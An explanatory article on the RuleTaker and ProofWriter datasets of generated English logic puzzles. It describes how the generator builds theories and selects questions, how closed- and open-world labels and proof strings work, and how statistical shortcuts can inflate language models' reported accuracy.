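# Statistical shortcuts in the RuleTaker and ProofWriter rule-reasoning datasets

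## Facts, rules, proofs and shortcuts: the terms needed

RuleTaker and ProofWriter are collections of short logic puzzles in English. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released them from 2020 on to train language models on deduction and measure how well they had learned it. A computer program generates every puzzle by making up a few facts about people or animals, adding a few rules, and working out what follows with a conventional symbolic reasoner. It then prints the facts and rules as simple sentences, along with a statement that the model has to judge. Because the program also computes the answer, researchers can produce as many correctly labelled examples as they like. Knowledge of the real world doesn't help with the puzzles, since the people and the rules are fictitious.

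Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, introduced RuleTaker and reported that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached 99% accuracy on puzzles not seen in training. They claimed that the model reproduces the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, but left open whether it "reasons". Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, repaired and extended the datasets and trained models to write a proof along with the answer.

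The question is how much of such scores comes from deduction and how much from regularities that the program accidentally leaves in its puzzles. In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) asked whether RuleTaker models had learned the intended reasoning or were "dependent on shallow heuristics and shortcuts". The best-known evidence concerns SimpleLogic rather than RuleTaker or ProofWriter, and people often confuse the three datasets. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles modelled SimpleLogic on RuleTaker.

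### One small theory

Here is a puzzle text in the style of the datasets, invented for illustration:

- Anne is big.
- Big people are rough.
- Rough people are green.
- If someone is young and rough then they are kind.

"Anne is big" is a fact: it gives a named individual a property. Facts in the datasets can also relate two individuals, as in "The dog eats the rabbit". The remaining sentences are rules. A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, and it applies to anyone who meets all the conditions. In Clark and colleagues' notation the rule about kindness reads

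is(?X, Young) ∧ is(?X, Rough) → is(?X, Kind)

where ?X stands for any individual and ∧ for "and". The facts and rules together form a theory. The statement that the model must judge goes by the name of question, although it has the form of a plain assertion such as "Anne is green".

Forward chaining is a mechanical way to find what follows from a set of facts and rules. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing. With the Anne theory, the first round starts from "Anne is big" and yields "Anne is rough". The second round uses that conclusion to derive "Anne is green". The rule about kindness never applies, because no fact or rule establishes that Anne is young. The third round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. It always stops on theories like these, because a handful of names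 and properties can form only a finite number of statements.

A proof shows how a conclusion follows from facts and rules. The proof of "Anne is green" starts with the fact "Anne is big". The rule about big people gives "Anne is rough", and the rule about rough people then gives "Anne is green". ProofWriter stores such proofs as graphs in which facts and rules alternate.

Proof depth is the number of rule applications along the longest branch of a statement's shallowest proof. "Anne is big" has depth 0 because the theory states it, "Anne is rough" has depth 1, and "Anne is green" has depth 2. If the theory also contained "Anne is young", then "Anne is kind" would have a proof with two branches. One would go straight from "Anne is young" to the rule about kindness, and the other would first establish that Anne is rough. The longer branch has two rule applications, so the depth would be 2.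 If the theory instead contained "Big people are green", then "Anne is green" would have a second proof with a single step, and its depth would fall to 1 because only the shallowest proof counts. Proof length, which Gaskell and colleagues also use, is the number of sentences from the theory that the proof contains. In the original theory, "Anne is green" has a proof length of 3 and a depth of 2.

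Depth also depends on what counts as one step. Someone could first merge two rules into "Big people are green" and only then apply the result to Anne. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) show in *Certify What You Plant* that a chain of five implications has one proof if the only permitted step is to apply a rule to something already known. If the solver may also merge implications, the chain has 42 proofs, and no single step occurs in all of them. They also audited 300 ProofWriter questions of depth 5, counting rule applications as steps, and found that the smallest proof had 5.05 steps on average, of which 4.74 occurred in every possible proof. So a model that gets those questions right without chaining rules has usually not found a shorter proof and must be using something else in the puzzle.

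### What to do when there is no proof

"Anne is kind" has no proof, and neither has "Anne is not kind". What label should such questions carry? The datasets use two conventions.

Under the closed-world assumption (CWA), a statement counts as false if it cannot be proved from the theory. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that no train runs at three in the morning because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption (OWA), a statement is Unknown if neither it nor its negation can be proved. RuleTaker uses the CWA, while ProofWriter has both CWA and OWA versions.

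| Question | What the theory yields | CWA | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is green | a proof of the statement | True | True |
| Anne is not green | a proof of its opposite | False | False |
| Anne is kind | no proof either way | False | Unknown |
| Anne is not kind | no proof either way | True | Unknown |

Tafjord and colleagues describe how to answer a question by deriving everything that follows from the theory. The answer is True if the question is among the results and False if its negation is. If neither is, the open-world answer is Unknown, while the closed-world answer depends only on the question's polarity, meaning whether it states a fact ("Anne is kind") or the negation of one ("Anne is not kind"). It is False for a positive question and True for a negated one.

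RuleTaker assigns a depth even to questions that have no proof, based on where the attempted proof fails. This annotated depth differs from proof depth because there is no proof to measure. Tafjord and colleagues use "N/A" instead when they report results by depth on their own versions of the data.

### "Not" inside a rule

Rules can also have negative conditions. For example, the theory could include the rule "If someone is rough and not young then they are quiet." Anne is rough, but no sentence establishes whether she is young.

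RuleTaker treats such conditions by negation as failure, meaning that a condition "not X" holds whenever X has no proof. "Anne is young" has no proof, so the condition holds and Anne is quiet. This can clash with ordinary judgement. Clark and colleagues give the example of the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Under their semantics, if there is no other information, it follows that the car is not working. In ProofWriter's open-world version, "not young" must itself be a stated fact or the conclusion of a rule. Neither is the case for Anne, so the new rule does not apply to her.

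In a theory without negation, an extra sentence can add conclusions but never remove one. With negation as failure, it can do both, which matters to anyone who edits theories to test a model. For example, adding "Anne is young" to the enlarged theory makes Anne kind, but she is no longer quiet.

Negation can also make rules circular. Given only "If Anne is not young then Anne is quiet" and "If Anne is not quiet then Anne is young", one can consistently hold either that Anne is quiet and not young or that she is young and not quiet, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them. A stratified theory has no circular dependence through "not", so a reasoner can work through its statements in layers, applying "not" only to statements in layers already completed, and reach exactly one set of conclusions.

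### Statistical features and shortcuts

Some properties of a puzzle can be found without deducing anything, such as the number of rules or facts, the length of the rules, and whether the question contains "not". Such a property is a statistical feature if it correlates with the label. The term comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SimpleLogic and uses the number of rules as its leading example. In a theory without negation, every additional rule is another chance to prove something, so a randomly chosen statement is more likely to have a proof when there are more rules. This correlation arises even if nobody builds it in, but whether it remains in a finished dataset depends on how the generator picks its questions.

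A correlation in the data does no harm until a model relies on it. A shortcut is a prediction rule that uses statistical features and works only while their correlation with the label holds. This adapts the definition in Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, for whom shortcuts are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. (Juran and colleagues also use the word for a proof with fewer steps than the generator intended. That is a sound piece of deduction and a different thing altogether.)

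In the Anne theory, a shortcut can get all four closed-world answers in the table right without checking a single fact about Anne. The shortcut is to find the rule whose conclusion mentions the property in the question, then assume that Anne has the property if the rule has one condition and lacks it if the rule has two. "Green" is the conclusion of a rule with one condition and "kind" of a rule with two, so the shortcut gives the answer that Anne is green and not kind. It still gives that answer if "Anne is young" is added to the theory, although she is now kind. If "Anne is big" is deleted instead, the shortcut still makes her green, although nothing follows any more.

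The recipe is invented, but it would beat guessing on many randomly generated theories because two conditions are harder to meet than one. Zhang and colleagues measured a related tendency in SimpleLogic, where the share of True labels falls as the average number of conditions per rule rises.

### Why a good test score cannot settle the matter

Machine learning researchers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Clark and colleagues did this with RuleTaker and also made sure that no theory appeared in both parts. A model therefore can't do well on the test just by memorising theories, but it can still use shortcuts, because the same program generated both parts and they contain the same correlations.

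Write f for the correct answer as a function of the puzzle, g for whatever the model computes, and P for the distribution of puzzles that the generator produces. Test accuracy is then

Pr(g(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from P.

This measures only how often the two functions agree on puzzles from P. A shortcut that agrees with deduction on 99% of them scores 99%.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position. A network could have passed the original test by using shape, position or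 the number of white pixels (moons are smaller).

RuleTaker has a real case of the same kind. Clark and colleagues trained a model on D0, the version of the dataset whose questions need no rule application, and it scored 100% on D0's own test set. On DMax, which has questions up to depth 5, it scored 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, and on the depth-5 questions it scored only 11.2%. The model had learned to treat every fact as false unless the text states it. For the Anne theory, this gives the right answer on "Anne is big" and "Anne is kind", but the wrong one on "Anne is green". Most questions at the greater depths ask about facts that do have proofs, so the model's depth-5 score was far below chance. Clark and colleagues reasonably found it unsurprising that a model trained without examples of chaining could not chain, but the perfect score on D0 did not show which rule the model was following.

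So the test puzzles have to change while the logic stays the same. Zhang and colleagues make this argument explicitly. "Anne is green" follows from the Anne theory whichever program wrote it, so f does not depend on the generator. A model that computes f should therefore keep its accuracy when a different program draws puzzles from the same space of possibilities. A model that relies on a shortcut may lose accuracy, because the correlation it uses can change with the program. The puzzles need to come from the same space because if they also bring new vocabulary or unfamiliar phrasing, a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with logic.

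Even a clean drop in accuracy shows only that g differs from f on some inputs. It does not identify the feature responsible or prove that the model ignores the rules. A model that chains rules correctly for three steps and then stops would also lose accuracy under a generator that favours long proofs. To test whether a particular feature is responsible, experimenters have to break its correlation with the label and change as little else as possible. A stable score does not prove deduction either, because two generators can share a correlation.

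Zhang and colleagues built SimpleLogic for comparisons of this sort, and its logic is narrower than RuleTaker's. It is propositional, meaning that each statement is an indivisible unit, true or false. It has no variables, relations or "not", and every statement concerns the same person, Alice. The Anne theory could be translated into SimpleLogic, because "Big people are rough" loses nothing when only one person exists, but the question "Anne is not kind" could not, because it needs "not". A SimpleLogic puzzle can have up to 120 rules, while a RuleTaker theory has at most nine. The finding that BERT, another pretrained language model, uses the number of rules to predict the answer comes from SimpleLogic. It makes similar behaviour on RuleTaker and ProofWriter plausible, but whether the number of rules predicts the answer there depends on how their generators make theories and choose questions.

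## How RuleTaker generates theories and questions

Clark and colleagues' program generates each theory at random, but it discards some theories and selects questions by a fixed procedure. It works in logical notation and translates the theories and questions into English only at the end.

Clark and colleagues used the generator to make five datasets, called D0, D1, D2, D3 and DMax. Each has 100,000 questions, with 25,000 from each of four kinds of theory. The kinds differ in whether the theory contains relations and whether it contains "not". Clark and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing.

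### Drawing the vocabulary

Type 1 theories describe people using only attributes. The generator draws on eight names, such as Anne and Harry, and 14 attributes, such as red, kind, young and furry. Type 2 theories describe animals and also contain relations. For these, the generator draws on ten animals, ten attributes and six relations (likes, chases, eats, sees, visits and needs).

Each theory uses only a small random subset of this vocabulary, so that words recur as they would in a real body of knowledge. Recurrence also makes chaining possible. The rule "Rough people are green" can extend a chain only if another fact or rule establishes that somebody is rough, and that would seldom happen if every rule drew freely from all 14 attributes.

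The paper gives conflicting figures for how many names, attributes and relations a theory uses. According to the main text, a Type 1 theory has four names and seven attributes, and a Type 2 theory has four names, five attributes and three relations. The appendix gives two to four names, one to five attributes and one to four relations. The released data match the main text on attributes. In a copy of RuleTaker on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, one theory gives Fiona alone seven attributes.

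Based on the figures in the main text, a Type 1 theory allows only 4 × 7 = 28 positive statements and a Type 2 theory only 4 × 5 + 3 × 4 × 4 = 68, including odd ones such as "The mouse visits the mouse". (The paper doesn't give these totals, only that there are fewer than 100.) Every question is about one of these statements or its negation.

### Building facts and rules

The generator next draws the numbers of facts and rules in the theory. A theory can have up to 16 facts. The maximum number of rules is nine according to the main text but eight according to the appendix. Indirect evidence for nine comes from a structured copy of the ProofWriter data on Hugging Face, which contains theories with one to nine rules. Tafjord and colleagues report that they regenerated those theories with the same distribution of fact and rule counts as RuleTaker. The appendix doesn't explain where a ninth rule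 would come from.

To make a fact, the generator picks a name and something to state about it. In Type 2 theories, it picks a relation with probability 0.7 and an attribute with probability 0.3. In theories with negation, it adds "not" to each fact, rule condition and rule conclusion with probability 0.2.

Each rule has one or two conditions, again at random. If the generator filled in the individuals at random as well, it would produce many rules whose parts had nothing to do with each other. Clark and colleagues therefore constrain the choice with three heuristics:

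- H1: The subject of the first condition is a named individual with probability 0.2 and otherwise a variable, which appears in English as "someone" or "something".
- H2: The object of a relation is always a named individual.
- H3: Every later subject in the rule must be a name or variable that the rule already contains.

In the invented rule "If something chases the cat and the cat is not big then it sees the dog," the first subject is the variable "something" under H1, and the object of "chases" has to be a named animal under H2. Under H3, the subject of the second condition could be either "something" or the cat, and here it is the cat. The subject of the conclusion could also be either one, and here "it" refers to "something". The object of the conclusion could be any animal, so the dog can appear there for the first time.

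The heuristics make the rules read more naturally, but they prevent any rule from having two variables, which excludes transitivity ("If one animal chases a second and the second chases a third, then ..."). Clark and colleagues avoided such rules because they were hard to express fluently in English.

Type 1 theories are even more restricted. They have no relations to introduce a second individual, so under H3 all the statements in a rule must be about the same person. Facts about Bob therefore never affect the answer to a question about Anne, and a model can ignore every other person in the theory and still reason correctly.

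A rule with one condition contains two statements, and a rule with two conditions contains three. If each statement has a 0.2 probability of being negated, 36% of the shorter rules and 49% of the longer ones should contain at least one "not", or about 42% overall. These percentages are calculated from the stated probabilities and apply before the generator discards anything.

### Discarding unsuitable theories

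The generator now runs forward chaining and records the proofs of every conclusion. It discards unstratified theories and inconsistent ones, which yield both a statement and its negation, for example when a fact states that Bob is kind and a rule implies that he is not. The check was imperfect, so a few bad theories with negation got into the released data.

The other filter sets a minimum depth. A theory in D3 must contain at least one conclusion whose shallowest proof takes three steps, and a theory in DMax at least one whose shallowest proof takes five. The generator makes a theory, derives its conclusions and starts again if none is deep enough, a method Clark and colleagues call "naive generate-and-test". It does not discard theories for being too deep, so theories in D1 can contain conclusions at depth 2 or more, but D1 has no questions about them.

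This filter changes what a typical theory looks like. Tafjord and colleagues published counts for ProofWriter's regenerated closed-world data, which show the effect:

| Dataset | Theories | Questions | Mean number of derived conclusions per theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 27,020 | 100,002 | 1.0 |
| D1 | 12,965 | 100,012 | 1.9 |
| D2 | 9,138 | 100,014 | 3.3 |
| D3 | 7,067 | 100,024 | 5.1 |
| D5 | 4,935 | 100,030 | 9.8 |

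D0 requires no derived conclusion, so its theories are closest to what the random choices produce without filtering. On average, only one new statement follows from a D0 theory, compared with almost ten from a theory in D5, which corresponds to RuleTaker's DMax.

The depth filter must also affect the number of rules. In a Type 1 theory, each step of a five-step chain needs a different rule, because all the steps concern the same person and every rule has only one conclusion. A Type 1 theory with fewer than five rules therefore can't enter DMax, although the generator may initially draw as few as one. This follows from the definitions, but the paper doesn't mention it. Whether the number of rules predicts the answer has to be tested separately for each dataset.

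### Choosing the questions

If the generator simply asked about random statements, the answers would be very unbalanced, since most statements in a typical theory have no proof. Clark and colleagues instead fix the mixture. For a dataset with target depth d, the generator goes through the depths from 0 to d and takes four questions for each:

| Kind of fact | Asked as it stands | Asked with its negation |
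|---|---|---|
| Proven at this depth | one question, True | one question, False |
| Unproven | one question, False | one question, True |

The True and False questions can use different proven facts, as long as both facts have the same depth. The unproven facts don't belong to any particular depth. The generator takes as many of them as it took proven facts, and flips half by adding "not". A theory has up to 4(d+1) questions, half of them True, which makes 4 for D0 and 24 for DMax.

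Half of the unproven facts are conclusions of rules that don't apply, such as "Gary is blue" when a rule makes certain people blue but Gary doesn't meet its conditions. The rest are other positive statements without a proof, including those that no rule could establish.

A D1 theory in the Hugging Face copy shows the recipe at work. Its facts are that Anne is blue, furry, red and round, and that Gary is furry, red and white. It has eight rules, here in shortened form:

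- furry and red → round
- furry and round → red
- furry → red
- smart and white → kind
- smart and furry → round (for Anne only)
- round and red → furry
- furry and smart → blue
- round → kind

There are eight questions, as expected for d = 1. The copy does not list a depth for each question, so the depths in the last column of the following table are worked out from the paper's definition.

| Question | Label | Where it comes from | Depth |
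|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is furry | True | stated fact | 0 |
| Anne is not furry | False | stated fact, negated | 0 |
| Gary is round | True | derived fact | 1 |
| Anne is not kind | False | derived fact, negated | 1 |
| Gary is not blue | True | conclusion of a rule that fails, flipped | 1 |
| Anne is smart | False | no rule concludes it | 0 |
| Anne is not white | True | no rule concludes it, flipped | 0 |
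| Gary is smart | False | no rule concludes it | 0 |

"Gary is kind" also follows from Gary being round, but the table omits it because it has depth 2. The unproven half of the table is split less evenly than the recipe prescribes, with one failed rule conclusion and three statements that no rule concludes. This is because only four statements about the theory's two people and seven attributes have no proof, and the generator used all of them.

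Other theories have too few suitable statements to reach 4(d+1) questions, which is one reason why that number is only an upper limit. In another D1 theory from the same copy, about a single tiger, only three statements lack a proof, and there are seven questions instead of eight. ProofWriter's regenerated data averages 3.7 questions per theory for D0, where the limit is 4, and 20.3 for D5, where it is 24.

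### Annotated depth

The annotated depth of a proven fact is its proof depth, and the negated question gets the same depth. For an unproven fact, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest failing branch of the attempted proof. If there are several ways to attempt a proof, they calculate this depth for each one and keep the largest.

The attempt to prove "Anne is smart" fails immediately because the theory contains neither that fact nor a rule for deriving it, so its annotated depth is 0. "Gary is blue" could be proved with the rule about furry and smart people. Gary is furry, but no fact or rule shows that he is smart, so the attempt fails after one rule and the depth is 1. If the theory also contained "Quiet people are blue" and "Young people are quiet", a second attempt would go from blue to quiet to young and fail at depth 2, and the annotated depth would become 2.

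The depth label therefore means different things for proven and unprovable facts. At depth 3, a question about a proven fact requires chaining three rule applications, whereas a question about an unprovable fact only requires checking that every possible proof fails, at least one of them three steps down. The mix of the two types also varies with depth. The DMax test set has 20,192 questions, of which 6,299 are at depth 0, 4,434 at depth 1, 2,915 at depth 2, 2,396 at depth 3, 2,134 at depth 4 and 2,003 at depth 5. Because the generation procedure selects about the same number of questions about proven facts at every depth, depth 0 can have no more than about 2,000 of them. On that estimate, roughly two thirds of the depth-0 questions are about unprovable facts, while nearly all of the depth-5 questions may be about proven ones.

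### Turning logic into English

The last step uses three sentence patterns for rules. The rule

is(?X, Young) ∧ is(?X, Round) → is(?X, Kind)

can come out as "If someone is young and round then they are kind", as "All young, round people are kind" or as "Young, round people are kind". The generator chooses at random for each rule. Rules with a relation always take the "if" form, because the shorter patterns work only for attributes. Some extra code improves fluency, for example by putting in pronouns, and "things" sometimes replaces "people". Otherwise the language hardly varies, and a model can read off the logical form of a sentence from a handful of cues.

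The original generator was a Lisp program. The Allen Institute for AI's *ruletaker* repository has a re-engineered Python version, but its example settings produce a different kind of data. The example grammar chooses the subject of each statement in a rule separately, so nothing enforces H3. The tool also pairs each theory with a randomly generated statement instead of selecting questions by depth. In the sample run in its documentation, 432 of 1,000 examples are True and 568 are False, whereas the original recipe aims for an even split. A correlation found in new "RuleTaker-style" data therefore may not exist in the 2020 datasets, and vice versa.

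### The reported accuracies

Clark and colleagues first trained RoBERTa-large on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams, and then trained a separate copy on each dataset. The model receives the theory and the question as text and returns a single number, with any number above zero counted as True. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one column for each training set.

| Test questions | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | DMax |
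|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 100 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| DMax, all questions | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| DMax, depth 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| DMax, depth 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| DMax, depth 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The well-known 99% is in the first row, but the D3 column is more interesting. The model trained only on questions up to depth 3 answered 97.6% of the depth-5 questions correctly, while the model trained up to depth 2 answered only 37.2%. The D3 model learned something that carries over to longer chains.

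The 97.6% is weaker evidence of deduction than it looks, because questions at depth 5 are mostly about facts that have proofs, and a model that tended to answer "provable" in theories with long chains would do well on them. The 98.9% on all of DMax is harder to explain that way, since DMax includes thousands of questions about unproven facts. But DMax shares its pools, heuristics and question recipe with D3, so testing on it can't reveal a shortcut that works at every depth.

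Clark and colleagues also tested other models. BERT, trained on D3, reached 95.3% on DMax, and ESIM, an older kind of network without large-scale pretraining, reached 79.6%. They ran a simpler model, DECOMP, to check that the datasets were not trivially solvable, and it scored 57.4%. That score makes a very crude shortcut unlikely, but there could still be one that DECOMP was too weak to learn. When they systematically replaced every word in D3 with a random one, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, so the model's prior knowledge of English seems to help it learn the task.

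Clark and colleagues leave open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'" and say it is unclear what the word would mean for a neural network. They also warn that the generator may under-represent or miss some important types of theory, which could leave a model with a "blind spot" that tests on generated data would not reveal.

### Test sets from outside the generator

Three further collections go some way towards testing for such blind spots, since people wrote their rules or reworded them.

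Birds is a classic logic puzzle about which birds can fly, with exceptions for ostriches and wounded birds. It has one theory, with six rules and seven facts, and 40 questions in two versions that differ only in wording ("is flying" or "can fly").

Electricity is a set of four hand-written rulebases about simple circuits. They have 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules, which describe when a light bulb glows, a bell rings or a radio plays. A program combines each rulebase with random facts about a particular circuit and generates questions by the usual procedure. These questions are used only for testing.

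ParaRules has 40,000 questions on about 2,000 Type 1 theories without negation. Crowdworkers reworded the facts and rules, so "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The model trained on D3 alone scored 66.1% on ParaRules, and a model trained on both datasets scored 98.8%.

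## What ProofWriter changed: open-world labels, repaired theories and full proofs

Clark and colleagues trained their models to output only True or False, while Tafjord and colleagues trained models to write out proofs as well. For this they released new theories in RuleTaker's style, in closed-world and open-world versions, with every proof of every conclusion. They also corrected some logical errors in the original RuleTaker theories.

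### Errors in RuleTaker's theories with negation

Every RuleTaker theory was supposed to be a valid program in Datalog, a simple rule language for databases. Tafjord and colleagues found that some theories containing "not" broke Datalog's requirements in three ways. The theories without "not", which supply half of the questions, did not have these problems.

Some theories contained negated facts, such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negated conclusions. These are redundant under the closed-world assumption, because Bob already counts as not red unless he can be proved red. An example theory printed by Clark and colleagues includes the fact "The bald eagle does not eat the dog" and a rule that concludes that somebody does not like the rabbit.

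A negated condition with a free variable can make a rule's conclusion depend on unrelated facts. Tafjord and colleagues give the example "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy." To apply this rule, a reasoner has to know who counts as "someone". If a theory mentions only Anne and Bob, and both are blue, the rule does not apply. Adding "Charlie is big" introduces a person who is not provably blue, so Bob becomes happy. The rule "If someone is round and not blue then they are nice" avoids the problem because "round" first picks out the people to check. A negated condition can also stand alone if it names the individual, as in "If Gary is not quiet then Gary is green", a rule in the repaired data.

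A bug in the stratification check let a few unstratified theories into the data, and their labels may be arbitrary. The Allen Institute for AI reports that its newer reasoner, Problog, throws an error on these theories, whereas the original Lisp program labelled them.

Tafjord and colleagues call the violations occasional but don't count them. For the closed-world version, they generated new theories without the errors, so "not" appears only in rule conditions. The errors seem to have had little effect on accuracy. Their All-At-Once model answered 99.2% of questions correctly when trained and tested on the original D5, and 99.6% on the repaired closed-world D5.

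The repairs were not meant to remove shortcuts. The new theories have the same distribution of fact and rule counts as the old ones, so any correlation between those counts and the labels may well remain.

### One theory under both assumptions

In the open-world version, Tafjord and colleagues kept negated facts and conclusions because they carry information there. They replaced negation as failure with "hard negation", which requires a condition such as "not kind" to be stated or derived. They regenerated the theories with negation for this version too, and recomputed the labels.

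Their opening example is valid under both assumptions. Its facts are that Erin is young (fact1), that Charlie is big (fact5) and blue (fact16), and that Dave is white (fact6). It has four rules:

- If someone is young and not kind then they are big (rule10).
- If someone is blue then they are kind (rule11).
- Kind people are young (rule12).
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet (rule18).

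The numbering has gaps in the original, and the labels below treat these eight sentences as the whole theory.

| Question | Closed-world label | Open-world label |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True, proven in three steps | True, proven in three steps |
| Erin is kind | False, no proof | Unknown |
| Erin is not kind | True, no proof that she is kind | Unknown |
| Erin is big | True, proven in one step | Unknown |
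| Erin is quiet | True, proven in two steps | Unknown |
| Erin is not quiet | False, the opposite is proven | Unknown |

Charlie is big and blue. Being blue makes Charlie kind, being kind makes Charlie young, and being both big and young makes Charlie quiet. This proof doesn't use "not", so it is valid under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions.

Nothing makes Erin blue, so nothing makes her kind, and under the CWA the condition "not kind" holds. Since she is also young, rule10 makes her big, and rule18 then makes her quiet. Under the OWA, the theory proves neither that Erin is kind nor that she is not, so rule10 does not apply and it no longer follows that she is big or quiet.

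Moving to the OWA therefore removes some proofs as well as relabeling the unprovable questions "Unknown". For example, "Erin is quiet" has a proof under the closed-world assumption but not under the OWA. Adding the fact "Erin is not kind" would restore the proof, but the repaired closed-world theories exclude such facts.

Edits also affect the two versions differently. If we add "Erin is blue" instead, she becomes kind under both assumptions. In the closed-world version, it no longer follows that she is big or quiet. In the open-world version, neither conclusion followed in the first place, so nothing is removed. Under hard negation, an extra sentence can never remove a conclusion, although it can make the theory contradict itself.

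Hard negation can also make a proof much longer. In one of Tafjord and colleagues' examples, the lion visits the tiger, and under one rule, anything that visits the tiger is not nice if the tiger is not red. To prove that the lion is not nice, a solver first has to prove that the tiger is not red. That takes four steps, because the tiger chases the lion, so it is big, so it visits the dog, so it chases the dog, so it is not red. Applying the rule about the tiger's visitors is the fifth step. A solver that could assume "not red" by default would need only that step.

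### Three labels, unevenly distributed

For unprovable questions, the closed-world label depends on whether the question is negated, so a model that can tell whether a proof exists must still take account of "not" to get the label right. In the open-world data, all unprovable questions share a separate label, whether or not they are negated.

Tafjord and colleagues describe the answers as equally divided among the labels, but this can only be approximate for D5. Its test set has about 2,000 questions at each proof depth from 0 to 5 and about 8,000 questions without a proof. If the provable questions split evenly between True and False, these rounded counts give open-world labels of about 30% True, 30% False and 40% Unknown. Always guessing Unknown would score about 40%, rather than the 33% expected from an equal split.

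Later papers use the labels differently, so an accuracy "on ProofWriter" can refer to quite different tasks. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) uses only open-world questions with the answer True or False. It leaves out Unknown, so a model never has to recognise that a proof is missing. The paper's stated reason is that closed-world problems with the answer False have no reasoning traces, but some do. "Charlie is not quiet", for example, is False under the closed-world assumption, and the proof that he is quiet shows why. *FaiRR* (2022) uses the open-world data with all three labels. It omits a comparison with PRover, an earlier proof-generating model, partly because PRover was trained on closed-world data.

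### How a proof becomes a string

Tafjord and colleagues represent a proof as a directed graph without cycles. Arrows run from each fact to the rules whose conditions it helps to meet, and from each rule to the fact that is its conclusion. The graph includes the intermediate conclusions, which PRover's proofs left out.

A language model outputs text, so the graph has to become a string. Tafjord and colleagues use Polish notation, which puts an operator before the things it applies to, as in "+ 2 3" for 2 + 3. The proof that Charlie is quiet reads:

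`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

After the string comes a list that spells out conc1, conc2 and conc3, because these conclusions are not sentences of the theory. From left to right, the symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| # | A rule application: the rule and its conclusion come next, then their support |
| rule18%conc1 | The rule about big and young people gives conc1, "Charlie is quiet" |
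| & | The rule has two conditions, and the support for each comes next |
| fact5 | "Charlie is big" meets one condition |
| # | Another rule application has to establish that Charlie is young |
| rule12%conc2 | The rule about kind people gives conc2, "Charlie is young" |
| # | Another rule application has to establish that Charlie is kind |
| rule11%conc3 | The rule about blue people gives conc3, "Charlie is kind" |
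| fact16 | "Charlie is blue" is in the theory, so the proof ends here |

The string runs from the final conclusion back to the facts, the reverse of forward chaining. If the fact in question is in the theory, the proof is just that fact's identifier. If there is no proof, the string is "None".

Closed-world proofs can also end in a "naf" leaf, which stands for a negated statement that holds by negation as failure. By the same conventions, the closed-world proof that Erin is quiet would be:

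`# rule18%conc1 & # rule10%conc2 & fact1 naf1 fact1`

Here conc1 is "Erin is quiet", conc2 is "Erin is big" and naf1 is the assumption that Erin is not kind. The fact that she is young appears twice because both rules need it. The proof includes no support for naf1, although a solver can justify it only by checking that no combination of facts and rules implies that Erin is kind. Proof depth doesn't count this check, so a shallow closed-world proof can require more work than its depth suggests.

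The identifiers differ between the paper's explanations, the model's input and the released files. In the model's input, facts and rules are both labelled "sent1", "sent2" and so on. The model writes "@" in place of "%" and "int" in place of "conc". The dataset page by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) uses arrows instead. In its example, the cow is big (triple1), big things chase the dog (rule3), and if the cow chases the dog then it sees the rabbit (rule2). The proof that the cow sees the rabbit runs from triple1 through rule3 to rule2, starting with the fact and ending with the conclusion.

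### Thousands of proofs for one question

The data include all possible proofs of each provable answer, and some D5 questions have more than 3,000. If a rule has two conditions and each can be proved in ten independent ways, the conclusion has 100 proofs. The data also include unnecessarily long proofs. For example, one D0 theory states that Harry is blue, red and green and also has the rule "Blue, red things are green", so the data list both the stated fact and the derivation from the rule as proofs that Harry is green.

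Tafjord and colleagues give a model credit only if its proof exactly matches one of the recorded proofs. This is fair because the dataset records all the proofs, so a model can get credit for any valid one. When trained and tested on the original D5, ProofWriter and PRover both answered 99.3% of the depth-5 questions correctly, but only 86.4% of ProofWriter's proofs and 65.1% of PRover's were correct.

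The gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy could come from shortcuts, since a model can get the answer right without having a proof. It could also come from small errors, because one wrong identifier in a long string makes the whole proof count as wrong. For unprovable questions, the proof score adds no evidence, because the correct "proof" is the word "None", which a model can write however it decided that the statement was unprovable. These questions make up about 40% of the D5 test set, so the overall proof score makes models look better at constructing proofs than they are.

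### Training examples for the two models

Tafjord and colleagues built both their models on T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. They used its largest version, with 11 billion parameters.

The All-At-Once model is trained to take a theory and a question as input and output the answer followed by the full proof. If a question has several proofs, the training example uses one of the shortest, chosen at random. Since T5 generates text from left to right, it outputs True, False or Unknown before the first proof step, so the written proof can't help it find the answer. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs are produced after the fact and may not reflect steps the model would actually take. A model trained on proofs in this format could therefore still use a shortcut to reach the answer.

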